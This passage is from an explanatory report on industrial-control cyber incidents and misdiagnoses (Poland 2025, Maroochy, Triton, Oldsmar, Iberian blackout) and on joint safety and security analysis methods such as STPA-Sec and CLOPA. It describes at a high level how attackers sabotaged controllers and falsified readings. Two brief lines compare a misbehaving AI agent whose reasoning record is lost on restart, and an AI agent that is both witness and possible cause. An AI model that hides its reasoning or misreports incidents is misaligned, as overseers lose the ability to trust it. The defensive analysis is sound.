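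A Polish minister said that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The attacks on the wind and solar farms can't have brought the grid that close to a blackout, because CERT Polska found that it would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The minister's figure matches the number of customers the heat plant serves.

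There was little doubt that this was an attack. The corrupted software on some of the controllers carried a version number that none of the farms had installed, so it had probably come from outside. The same wiper appeared at a farm and at the heat plant. Investigators disagreed only about the culprit. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska pointed to a group that analysts link to the FSB, Russia's security service, while ESET and Dragos had named a different Russian group with moderate confidence. A second wiper, used against the manufacturer, did not help identify the attacker, because a language model had probably written much of it and it had no distinctive features to compare with older malware. In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed the FSB, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

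The steam turbine and water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people, had also stopped that morning. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the national team, which knew about the other attacks, treated the stoppage as a possible attack. After more than three months of work, the team confirmed that it was one.

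Some of the evidence against the contractor theory was at the plant from the start. According to staff, the controllers had stopped and a password blocked any change to them. The attackers had also reset ten network devices and given them unreachable addresses, which is hard to explain as maintenance. This resembles the disabled converters in Ukraine in 2015, but nobody in Poland had watched a cursor move, and the contractor on site was a plausible culprit. The plant's staff may not have known the most suspicious fact, that dozens of other energy sites had failed on the same day.

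### Restoring service before the cause is known

Operators can seldom wait for an investigation. The staff of the smaller Polish plant worked fast enough that no customer lost heat, and nobody would have wanted them to leave the turbine off for three months. But they started repairs at about 7:30 a.m., and the attacker was active in their network until about 10:10 and could have undone whatever they fixed. This is a realistic worry because an attacker, unlike a broken part, can adapt to a repair. At the larger heat plant, the attackers tried a modified wiper the same day the first one was blocked.

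In Kyiv, the danger was to the equipment. If Slowik is right, the attackers were counting on a quick restoration. Ukrenergo's staff began restoring power within half an hour, about six months before the public learned that the malware included a tool for attacking relays. The staff had not recognized that part of the attack, and they were safe from it because it failed.

Quick repairs can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The Polish staff reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded backups of their programs. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that nobody could recover them. The attackers had also wrecked the device they had used to enter the plant. CERT Polska could reconstruct their route largely because a router at a wind farm ran older software that kept its event log through a reset, and because the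 mobile network operator had its own records. Restarting a misbehaving AI agent from a clean copy could likewise get the pump running again but erase the record of what the agent had read and how it had reasoned.

In 2015, the Ukrainian crews largely avoided these problems by closing the breakers by hand. They did not have to clean or reset the control computers first, and a breaker in manual mode was presumably out of the attackers' reach. SANS warned that running a grid without its control center is also risky, and that companies that depend more on automation might not be able to restore much of their network by hand.

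After the 2015 attack, the US team advised companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The E-ISAC report recommended that companies be able to block commands from suspect machines until they could return control to machines known to be good. It also suggested copying the disks of some control computers every six to twelve months, so that investigators would have a normal state to compare with.

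CERT Polska concluded from the smaller plant's case that companies should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record points out that European law requires less. If the plant had not reported what it took to be a contractor's error, the national team would probably never have examined it, and the stoppage would have been recorded as a maintenance accident.

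## Incidents first given the wrong cause

At the smaller Polish heat plant, staff blamed a contractor for damage that attackers had done. Engineers made a similar mistake at an Australian sewage system in 2000 and at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. In Illinois in 2011, officials made the opposite mistake and reported a foreign attack that had not happened. Officials in Florida may have made the same mistake in 2021. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, a cyberattack remained a possibility for weeks, until investigators could explain the collapse without one.

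### Maroochy Shire: commands that passed for teething troubles

Early in 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and the computer lost contact with pumping stations. The control system, which linked 142 stations by radio, was new. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* reports that Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of water and sewage, later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. Staff also suspected badly implemented software or interference from a neighboring control system, according to Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, which reports a talk by the utility's operations coordinator, Mark Tripcony.

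These guesses were sensible because the system had produced up to three or four faults a day even before the trouble started, and it kept no log of its radio messages, so nobody could see where a bad command had come from. The installer, Hunter Watertech, checked the system and reinstalled all the software, but the faults continued. Pump settings also kept changing in ways the system could not have made automatically.

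In early February, Hunter Watertech added a program that recorded all radio traffic, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022). An employee named Yager noticed that the messages corrupting the system seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed its identification number from 14 to 3, so any further message from "station 14" had to come from someone else's device.

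On March 16, such messages arrived during a new round of malfunctions. Yager blocked them for a while, but then briefly lost his own connection to the network, and the intruder came back as station 1. A faulty radio might send bad messages under the wrong station number, but it would be unlikely to switch to a new number after someone blocked the old one. Tripcony remembered a similar incident at about 11 one night, when an engineer changing settings at the pumping stations saw them keep changing back for half an hour.

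The intruder was Vitek Boden, Hunter Watertech's former site supervisor, who had resigned in December 1999 and then failed to get a job with the council. On the evening of April 23, someone using station 4's number disabled the alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden's car around 10 p.m. They found a pumping-station computer set to number 4, a radio tuned to the council's frequencies, and a laptop with Hunter Watertech's configuration program, last used at 9:31. The laptop's startup and shutdown times fit the attacks in Yager's log.

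In his defense, Boden returned to the original explanation, arguing that a malfunction or an error by council staff could have caused some of the messages. He pointed to identical messages that arrived the same day from numbers 0, 99 and 4. The prosecution attributed only those from number 4 to him. Yager testified that maintenance staff had sent the others, and a former project engineer thought they had come from people trying to repair the damage. If so, the repair work had produced log entries that looked like the attack.

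The jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss write that a court rejected his appeal, but according to the case record at Queensland Judgments, the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 and refused him leave to appeal against the sentence.

Engineers confirmed on March 16, nearly two months after the first faults, that a person was causing them. Idaho National Laboratory puts the incident's cost at A$176,000 for the council and more than A$500,000 for Hunter Watertech. The wrong diagnosis accounts for only part of that cost, because the big spill, about 800,000 liters of raw sewage, came on March 26, ten days after the confirmation. The engineers still didn't know who or where the intruder was, and the crews they sent to work the pumps by hand could not prevent the overflow.

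### Triton: a safety controller that passed its tests

On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a Schneider Electric Triconex controller, part of the plant's safety instrumented system, shut down part of a petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. E&E News later identified the site as Petro Rabigh. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated a second shutdown there that August, said Schneider attributed the first to a mechanical failure. The plant restarted.

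The main evidence for a mechanical failure was that nothing else seemed to be wrong. Schneider disputes Gutmanis's account. It told Dark Reading (*Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, 2019) that the plant had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, which found no fault in them. Cutting the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could not have identified a cyberattack. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant, but Schneider said it was not on site.

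Whichever account is right, nobody seems to have looked for an intruder. Gutmanis said in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that the June inquiry covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. If Schneider's account is correct, the laboratory found that the controller was working properly and had shut down the plant for no known reason. With no mechanical cause found, the cause of the shutdown should have remained an open question.

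On Friday, August 4, at 7:43 p.m., six safety controllers malfunctioned and the plant shut down again. Gutmanis told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that he first heard of this as a mechanical problem. Plant staff only wanted a security analyst on the phone to make sure nothing else was wrong. When he asked for details, he learned that staff had also seen odd logins.

By the time his team arrived, about two weeks after the shutdown, they suspected an insider or a contractor. They first used the engineering software to compare the program running on the controllers with the engineers' copy, and the two did not match. The team then copied the contents of the engineering workstation, the computer that programs the controllers, and found malware later named Triton. The plant's firewall had logged successful and failed connections, and some remote sessions coincided with the creation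 of the attackers' files on the workstation. The team traced those sessions to someone outside the company, which made an insider unlikely. When the team checked the workstation again, someone had deleted the malware, but the team had already copied it.

Each of the plant's controllers had a physical key that had to be in the programming position before anyone could change its software. Staff had left the keys of six controllers in that position, and operators had been clearing the daily alerts about it.

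The August findings also changed the explanation for the June shutdown. In March 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against an employee of a Russian defense research institute. Prosecutors allege that Triton caused a fault that made the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* adds that the intruders had put an early version of the malware on one controller, which triggered the first shutdown within minutes. No court has tested these allegations, but they fit what the responders found. On the day prosecutors unsealed the charges, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* warned that the group behind the malware was still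 a danger.

The error gave the attackers about two more months in the network, and Gutmanis said they ran their programs several times in that period. It probably also led to the second shutdown, which, like the first, lasted about a week. The consequences could have been far worse. According to the prosecutors, the attackers designed Triton to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. Stuxnet had hidden its sabotage in a similar way. The affected controllers protected equipment that handles hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill within moments. The plant discovered the attack only because a defect in the malware triggered the shutdowns it was supposed to prevent.

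A better laboratory test in June would probably not have found the malware. Marina Krotofil, who analyzed Triton for the security company FireEye, told Rhysider that Triton sat in the controller's working memory, which a restart erases. The workstation and the firewall logs were better places to look, but an engineer investigating a mechanical failure had no reason to examine either.

### The Illinois water pump: a contractor on vacation

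In November 2011, a pump failed at Curran-Gardner, a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A computer repairman found a login from a Russian internet address in the control system's records. On November 10, the state's terrorism and intelligence center reported that hackers had stolen passwords from the control software's supplier and burned out the pump by switching the system on and off. Joe Weiss, who had coauthored the Maroochy case study three years earlier, made the report's contents public a week later, and the story became national news.

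The center based its report of a hack on genuine evidence. Someone had logged in from Russia with a valid password, and the pump had burned out. But the login dated from June, five months before the pump failed, and the username listed beside the Russian address belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. Mimlitz told Kim Zetter of *Wired*, for *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (2011), that he had logged in during a family vacation in Russia because the district had asked him to look at some data. Nobody called him before the center issued its report.

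The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI sent a team to the district to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect logs. On November 22, less than two weeks after the initial error, they announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. The pump turned out to have failed for ordinary reasons.

The false report used up investigators' time and spread within the government, but it did no further harm to the water supply. In a 2012 report on intelligence-sharing centers, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office had repeated the story, and that almost nothing in the first accounts was accurate.

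The investigators mistakenly connected two unusual events. If a pump breaks within minutes of an intruder logging in, the timing is evidence of a connection. A gap of five months is hardly any evidence, particularly since pumps eventually wear out anyway. The foreign address made the login look suspicious, but it showed only the user's location and couldn't establish whether the user had permission.

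### Oldsmar: an intruder nobody could confirm

On February 5, 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that the cursor on his screen was moving by itself. Someone appeared to be using the plant's remote-access software to raise the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye), which is used to control the water's acidity. The operator immediately restored the original setting. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to tamper with the city's water, and that week a joint advisory by the FBI, CISA and other agencies described unauthorized access.

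The setting had risen from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2025). Plant officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply, and the plant had alarms to warn staff of dangerous chemical levels. The case for a hacker consisted of the changed setting, the operator's account and the plant's weak security. The security weaknesses, which included remote access with poor password protection, made an intrusion possible but didn't show that one had occurred.

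Dragos found that a computer on the city's network had visited a contractor's website containing malicious code on the same day the setting was changed, which seemed to explain how the hacker got in. After investigating the code, Dragos concluded that it had nothing to do with the change. Without that investigation, the code could have been mistaken for confirmation of the attack, as the Russian login was in Illinois.

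In March 2023, two years after the incident, Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager when it happened, told a conference that there had been no hack. According to Braithwaite, the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and thought that the employee who reported the intruder had probably caused the change himself. The FBI's Tampa office was more cautious, saying that it had been unable to confirm that a targeted cyber intrusion had started the incident.

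Braithwaite described a finding that an employee probably did it, while the FBI publicly said only that it could not confirm an attack. The FBI's statement could mean that the records pointed to the employee's own keyboard, or that they were too poor to settle the matter. Employee error alone also doesn't explain why the operator described a cursor that he was not controlling. He could have been mistaken or unwilling to admit an error, but the published evidence doesn't show whether either is true. An employee's error still seems more likely than an attack, mainly because the FBI had access to the plant's computers and could not confirm an intrusion.

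In Ukraine in 2015, staff at several companies saw their cursors move on their own, and evidence of malware supported their reports. The public account of the Oldsmar incident relies on what one person reported seeing on one screen.

Nobody drank contaminated water in Oldsmar, so any harm from the error comes from the conclusions that others drew from it. Idaho National Laboratory analyzed the case as an attack, attributing six techniques to the attacker and listing 23 signs that staff might have noticed. If there was no attacker, utilities that learn to watch for these signs are drawing lessons from an attack that never happened. The plant's remote access needed better protection in either case.

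### The Iberian blackout: a suspicion that investigators tested

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Many people immediately suspected a cyberattack, and the head of Andalusia's regional government publicly called one likely. They had little evidence beyond the size and speed of the collapse, but the attacks on Ukraine's grid were well known. Other officials neither endorsed the theory nor ruled it out. On April 29, Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, said it had found no intrusion into its control systems. That day, a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage.

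Red Eléctrica had reported only on its own systems, and an attacker could have gone through someone else's. Thousands of solar and wind farms fed the grid, many of them small and remotely controlled. The Spanish government therefore set up a committee to investigate cybersecurity as well as the electrical events. The national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, and the intelligence service's cybersecurity center took part in the cybersecurity investigation. They examined information from the computer systems of the grid operator and of companies that generate and distribute power. INCIBE also asked operators of renewable plants about remote access and anything unusual before the blackout.

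The committee published its report on June 17, seven weeks after the blackout. It had found security weaknesses, but no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outage. That finding alone would have left some doubt, since intruders can delete their traces, as they tried to do in Saudi Arabia. But the electrical records showed how the grid could have collapsed without an intruder, which removed most of the doubt.

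According to the committee, the cause was excessive voltage. Grid operators keep voltage down partly by having power plants absorb reactive power, the part of an alternating-current grid's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Half an hour before the blackout, voltage and frequency began to swing abnormally. Red Eléctrica took steps that calmed the swings but raised the voltage. Too few conventional plants were available to bring it back down, and some of those running absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Generators then began to disconnect, as they are designed to do when the voltage gets too high. Each loss pushed the voltage up further and caused more generators to disconnect, in some cases before the voltage had reached the permitted limit.

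An expert panel under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructed the same chain of events in a factual report in October 2025. In its final report, in early 2026, the panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including the swings, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators. Neither the panel nor the Spanish committee needed an attacker to explain any step. An attacker could have disconnected the first generators, but the voltage is enough to explain the cascade, and investigators who searched the computer systems found no sign of an attack.

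Red Eléctrica and the power companies agree that this was a failure of the grid and not sabotage, but they still dispute who was responsible. Red Eléctrica blamed power plants that had not controlled the voltage as the rules required, while the power companies blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few plants.

Because the authorities never settled on a wrong cause, the suspicion had little effect beyond the work of checking it. The grid operators restored power without waiting to learn the cause, finishing by around midnight in Portugal and by early the next morning in almost all of Spain.

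### The evidence that settled the cases

Physical inspection could support either an attack or an accident. Yager found nothing wrong with station 14 and concluded that the bad messages had another sender. Schneider, by its own account, found nothing wrong with the safety processors in June 2017, but nobody followed this up. In Illinois, the inspection supported an ordinary pump failure. When inspection finds no fault, investigators should therefore look outside the suspect device, which requires someone with access to the rest of the network.

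Logs were most useful when investigators could compare records controlled by different people. At Maroochy, the utility's radio log fit the times on Boden's laptop. At Petro Rabigh, the firewall's connection records fit the creation times of files on the workstation. The Illinois login record was accurate from the start, but investigators misread it because they didn't compare it with anything else. Logs also help only if they are started early enough and preserved. Maroochy had no radio log when the faults began, and the processors from Petro Rabigh had lost the data in their memory before the laboratory received them.

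Interviews were the easiest way to get evidence and sometimes the fastest. Mimlitz could have explained the Russian login in one call, and investigators could easily have checked his answer against travel records and the district's request. The Oldsmar operator's account was harder to check because he was both the main witness and a possible cause of the event. An AI agent that reports an intruder at its own controls would also be both.

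## Analyzing accidents and attacks together

The engineers who investigated the first shutdown at Petro Rabigh looked for a broken part, not an intruder. Industry usually separates accidents from attacks in advance as well, with safety engineers studying how a new plant could fail by accident and security engineers studying how someone could attack it. Several methods now combine the two analyses, treating a fault and a compromise as different causes of the same harm.

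### Failure rates and opponents

Safety engineers deal mostly with equipment that fails at random. A company that has sold thousands of valves knows roughly how many stick each year, and a designer can assume that new valves will stick about as often. Designers also rely on failures being independent. If a level sensor fails one time in 100, and a second sensor with its own wiring is equally reliable, both will fail only about one time in 10,000.

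Security engineers can't reason like this, because an intruder who can falsify one sensor can probably falsify an identical one too. Attackers also adapt to defenses, as those in Poland did after security software blocked their first wiper.

The gap widened because most industrial control systems developed from devices without a network connection (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems*), and their designers considered security only after connecting them.

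One reason to analyze accidents and attacks together is that they can cause the same harm. A town's water tank can overflow because of a jammed float or a forged reading, and a second gauge helps against both. The utility can change the design of its plant, but it has little control over potential attackers and may not know who they are.

Sun and colleagues compare 19 approaches to analyzing accidents and attacks together. *Review of cybersecurity risk analysis methods and tools* (Alanen, Linnosmaa and colleagues, 2022) cites another survey that covered 68 such approaches and still called for a standard method that would work in any industry.

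### STPA and STPA-Sec in a chiller plant

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies hazards that arise from unsafe control actions as well as from broken parts. An accident can happen even when every part works, for example when two controllers give commands that are each sensible but harmful together. STPA-Sec, its security extension, follows the same steps and adds deliberate causes in the last one. *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020) applies a refined version of STPA-Sec to a plant that supplies chilled water to the buildings of a large facility.

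The analysis begins with the losses the owner cannot accept. Khan and Madnick chose two, physical damage to critical equipment and failure to supply chilled water, and stated both without specifying a cause.

The next step is to list the hazards, which are states of the plant that can lead to a loss and that its own controls can prevent. For example, a chiller might run outside its temperature, pressure or flow limits, or start its pumps and valves in the wrong order. Reversing each hazard gives a rule, such as that the chiller must stay within its pressure limits.

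The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of which machines, people and organizations control what. At the bottom, a PLC sets the speed of the compressor motor through a frequency converter. Above it are the plant's DCS, the operators, the engineers who approve the operators' procedures, management and the regulators.

Once the diagram is finished, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give a command at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Khan and Madnick listed ten unsafe variants of the command to increase the compressor's speed. In one, the PLC speeds up the motor before the lubricating oil is ready, which can destroy the compressor within minutes.

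The last step is to work out causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe action could happen. The analysts go around the control loop and consider, for example, a wrong reading, a controller that behaves wrongly, a bad instruction from a higher level, and a command that never reaches the machine.

### One unsafe action and its causes

In one of the ten unsafe variants, the PLC does not increase the motor's speed when the compressor is running at a critical speed. At these speeds the compressor resonates, which can damage its bearings and shaft. The frequency converter normally stores a list of critical speeds and skips over them.

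An intruder could deliberately alter the list, because the converters at this plant accept changes to it over the network. The motor could then run at a damaging speed even though every part was working as configured.

The study lists as accidental an operator who does not know that particular chiller's critical speeds and so does nothing to stop the damage. This ignorance lets the damage continue but does not start it, and in the study's scenario something has already overridden the operator's settings. The study also lists a maintenance contractor who unknowingly brings in malware on a laptop or memory stick. The contractor's part is an accident, but the incident is still a compromise because an outsider's malware changes the speed.

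Most of the causes that Khan and Madnick list for this action are deliberate, but the method also allows purely accidental ones. For example, an engineer who typed the wrong speeds into the converter during a repair would produce the same list of speeds, and the same resonance, as the intruder.

Khan and Madnick recommend converters that do not accept such changes over the network, which would stop this intruder but not the engineer at the machine. They also recommend keeping a printed list of critical speeds in the control room and giving operators a way to read the speed that bypasses the control system, such as a camera pointed at the display of a separate sensor. Operators would shut the chiller down if that display and the control screen showed different speeds. The printed list and the separate sensor help against both the typing error and the attack.

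The study also traces the weakness to a management decision to allow this type of converter. A search for parts that might break would probably have missed that decision. However, the study demonstrates its method on a typical plant and doesn't compare the results with those of another method.

### From the diagram to the devices

A diagram of commands and readings leaves out the switches, cables and computers that carry them, even though intruders have to get through this equipment. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) adds a second diagram that maps every controller and signal to actual devices, and demonstrates the method with an example from the power grid. According to Sun and colleagues, the method also treats safety and security equally by extending STPA's guidance on causes to cover attacks.

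Shin, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs*, tried the method on a test rig for a nuclear power plant's condensate system, which turns used steam back into water. The rig works like the town's water tank, except that its PLC also has a valve for lowering the level. In the first diagram, the setpoint travels from the operator's screen to the controller, and the measured level travels from the controller to a simulator of the whole plant. The second diagram shows that both signals pass through the same network switch, so a broken or compromised switch could affect both.

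Shin and colleagues identified 11 hazardous control actions. In one, the valve receives no signal to open, the water rises, and the turbine shuts down. They compared STPA-SafeSec with four other joint methods and rated it the only one that analyzes how safety and security factors depend on each other, but they did not consider it user-friendly.

### Stuxnet in hindsight

Nourian and Madnick, in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, applied the same approach to Stuxnet, using CAST, a relative of STPA for accidents that have already happened. They drew the control loops of an enrichment plant and looked for missing checks. In the five loops that mattered most, they found 35 threats, which they sorted into five groups:

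- components that do not check their inputs and outputs
- no check on who sent a command or where it arrived
- no way to predict how one control loop affects another
- no check that software is authentic
- unprotected communication between components

These gaps fit what Stuxnet did. It could replay old readings because nothing in the plant verified that they were genuine. Nourian and Madnick argue that a conventional failure analysis would have missed this, because it checks whether each sensor works, and a working sensor passes even if malware replaces its reading on the way to the controller. Their main remedy is a separate check that compares reported results with a simulation of what the command should have done.

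This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because Nourian and Madnick already knew how the attack worked and derived the threats partly from it. The gaps are also general enough to fit many plants, so a designer with the same list before Stuxnet would not have known which to close first. The method did identify a danger that Stuxnet did not exploit, which is the best sign that it can find something new. The malware sat between the controllers and the machines, so it could have delayed the reports from the centrifuges, and the control system might then have issued wrong commands.

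### Adding attacks to a failure calculation

STPA produces lists of causes but no probabilities. An owner deciding how reliable a safety system must be needs a number, and chemical companies often get it from layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which they have used since the late 1990s. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds attacks to this calculation and calls the result CLOPA. Its example is a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. The reactor is simulated, but the control equipment, at the researchers' laboratory in Qatar, is real.

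The ordinary formula is

$$f = \sum_i \lambda_i \, p_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the number of times per year that cause $i$ occurs, $p_i$ is the probability that every existing layer of protection then fails, and $f$ is the expected number of accidents per year. LOPA assumes that the layers fail independently, so $p_i$ is the product of their individual failure probabilities.

For example, the study assumes that the reactor's control system breaks down once in ten years. The operators then fail to isolate the reactor one time in ten, and the dike around it fails one time in 100. That makes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents per year, or 100 in a million years. Other causes bring the total to 113. The target is at most one accident in a million years, so a safety instrumented system may fail at most once in 113 times it is needed. Engineers call this a risk reduction factor of 113.

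An attack can affect this calculation in several ways. It can start the trouble, which the study assumes happens once in 100 years. It can disable the safety system, which ordinary LOPA expects to fail only by breaking down. It can also do both, because at many plants a data link connects the control system to the safety system. The probability that an attack disables the safety system is

$$P[S_c] = P[A_S] + P[A_B]\,P[A_{BS}] - P[A_S]\,P[A_B]\,P[A_{BS}]$$

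Here $A_S$ is a successful direct attack on the safety system, $A_B$ is a successful attack on the control system, and $A_{BS}$ is the intruder successfully moving from the control system into the safety system. The formula's last term avoids double-counting cases in which both routes succeed.

Because of the link, a designer can no longer get the chance that both systems fail by multiplying their separate probabilities. Tantawy and colleagues work out the joint probability and arrive at a limit on how often the safety system may break down when needed. With the study's figures for the rest of the plant, and with $a$ for $P[A_S]$ and $b$ for $P[A_{BS}]$, the limit is

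$$P[S_p] \le \frac{1 - 148.68\,a - 7.6\,b\,(1-a)}{117\,(1-a) - 7.6\,b\,(1-a)}$$

The 1 in the numerator represents the total permitted risk, one accident in a million years. The terms after it are the share of that risk due to attacks, and the risk from ordinary breakdowns must not exceed the remainder. The required risk reduction factor is one divided by the limit.

| Assumption about attacks | Required risk reduction factor |
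|---|---|
| Ordinary LOPA | 113 |
| Intruders can compromise the control system but never the safety system | 117 |
| A direct attack on the safety system succeeds with probability 0.3%, and an attack through the control system's link with 4.26% | 500 |
| The same two probabilities are 0.4% and 3% | about 650 |
| A direct attack succeeds with probability 0.68% or more | no safety system is reliable enough |

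The study set a design target of 500. In its example, engineers produced a design with a factor of 600, but a security review then found the probabilities in the fourth row, which raised the requirement above 600. The engineers had to revise the design and raised its factor to 650. A designer using ordinary LOPA would have stopped at 113, less than a quarter of the original target. The last row matters more than these figures because it means that, beyond a certain point, better hardware cannot make up for poor security.

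### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

The main objection to CLOPA is that these probabilities lack the kind of evidence that supports failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of thousands of similar valves, but past attacks on other companies are a much weaker guide to whether someone will attack this reactor, or succeed. Tantawy and colleagues concede that researchers dispute such estimates and have no agreed data. They based their figures for the control system on their own attempts to break into it and on a public database of software flaws, and they present the case study as an illustration.

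Tantawy and colleagues reply by first splitting the attack rate by where the attacker starts. For insiders, a company can estimate the rate from the number of employees with access to each part of the network and the hours they work. For outsiders, they admit that an accurate estimate is impossible. They suggest using a probability distribution based on factors such as how well known the company is and whether attacks in its country are increasing, and they accept that this distribution would change over time.

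They also tested how sensitive the result is to the estimates. When the attack probabilities are small, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a successful direct attack shifts the required factor by about 15 percent. That shift would seldom matter, because safety integrity levels, the standard grades for safety systems, are a factor of ten apart. They warn that the result becomes far more sensitive near the point where no design is good enough.

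This reply fails because their own design target is already too close to that point. If the chance of a successful direct attack is 0.2 percent instead of 0.3, their formula gives a required factor of about 300 instead of 500. At 0.4 percent the factor is about 1,400, which is in the next grade up, and at 0.46 percent no design meets the target. It is hard to believe anyone can estimate this chance to a tenth of a percentage point.

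The study also assumes that operators step in nine times out of ten, even during an attack. But Stuxnet showed the operators at Natanz normal readings throughout its pressure attack. An attacker who did the same at the reactor would remove this layer of protection, and the required factor would be much higher than 500.

But leaving attacks out amounts to estimating their probability at zero. CLOPA is probably most useful for comparing designs, for example to see whether money would be better spent on securing the link or on a more reliable valve. Similarly, Alanen and colleagues liked the idea of adding cybersecurity to LOPA, but thought it needed more work to be fully usable and that other analyses would have to identify the threats.

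### Security first or safety first

STPA-Sec considers attacks only at the end, so analysts may overlook threats with no obvious connection to the hazards they have already found. In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) tried the reverse order on Revolt, a 3-meter model of a planned autonomous ship that they had previously analyzed with safety first.

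This time Torkildson and colleagues began with a data flow diagram, which shows what information moves between the parts of a system. They looked for security threats in the diagram, then for unsafe control actions. They found four more types of communication that needed encryption, including messages from the remote controller to the boat and from the boat's cameras to its controllers. Tampering with any of these could lead to an unsafe action. They concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks, and recommended a security analysis both before and after the safety analysis.

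The comparison can't show that the order made the difference, because the team had analyzed the same boat before and may have benefited from practice, and because it used a new type of diagram. In a separate trial, the team had already drawn a data flow diagram after the safety analysis and found five threats that STPA-Sec alone had missed. The study also doesn't report how many unsafe control actions each order produced. Its results strongly support drawing the diagram, but are only weak evidence for preferring one order.

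### Where safety and security conflict

Sun and colleagues describe cases in which safety and security conflict. A European luxury car unlocks its doors if it rolls over, which improves safety but also makes the car easier to break into. In a plant, a login that keeps intruders away from a safety function also delays the operator who needs that function in an emergency.

The link between the reactor's control and safety systems creates a similar conflict. Many plants have such a link because each system collects data from sensors that the other cannot read. Cutting it would close a route for attackers, but operators would see less of what was happening. Software updates close security holes but can also cause trouble. Nourian and Madnick mention a nuclear power plant that accidentally shut down after an update.

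A joint analysis should reveal such conflicts during the plant's design, when they are easy to resolve. But Sun and colleagues found only a few methods that check for them, and several others whose developers only claim that they help.

### How the standards divide the work

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, covers a safety system from the first hazard assessment through design and operation to decommissioning. According to Tantawy and colleagues, the standard strongly recommends complete separation between control and safety systems, including their sensors, valves and power supplies. The IEC 62443 series, which covers the security of industrial control systems, has its own process. Part 3-2 divides a plant into zones and the connections between them, and requires an initial risk assessment followed by a detailed one.

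A safety integrity level is a range of failure probabilities, while a security level in IEC 62443 describes the threat a zone should withstand, from a person who causes a breach through carelessness to a skilled group with ample resources. There is no accepted way to convert one into the other.

Safety and security standards do overlap in places. Since its 2016 edition, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety system. Cyber PHA, a security assessment method, starts from the harms that earlier safety studies identified. Alanen and colleagues report that the creator of Cyber PHA chaired the work on IEC 62443-3-2 and says that the standard documents the method.

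IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, gives guidance on using safety and security standards together. Under this guidance, safety and security remain separate tasks that the specialists coordinate. Security specialists protect the safety system, and safety engineers then evaluate it on the assumption that this protection works. In the reactor example, a safety engineer who assumed this would calculate a factor of 117, not 500.

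There are still good reasons to keep the analyses separate. New software flaws appear constantly, whereas a valve's failure rate hardly changes, so a combined calculation would need frequent revision. Joint methods that start from physical harm can also miss attacks that only steal information. Torkildson and colleagues criticize STPA-Sec for this, and Sun and colleagues make the same criticism of CLOPA. Shin and colleagues deliberately left out confidentiality because a leak does not directly endanger the plant. Alanen and colleagues note that security engineers may also do better work with their own established tools than with methods that resemble safety studies.

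Separate analyses are reliable only if someone checks the assumptions each one takes from the other. If the security team at the reactor can reduce the chance of a successful direct attack only to 0.3 percent, the safety team needs to know this before it settles on 117. For most plants, two analyses with a shared list of harms and a joint check at the end are probably more practical than a single merged analysis.

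### AI systems as controllers

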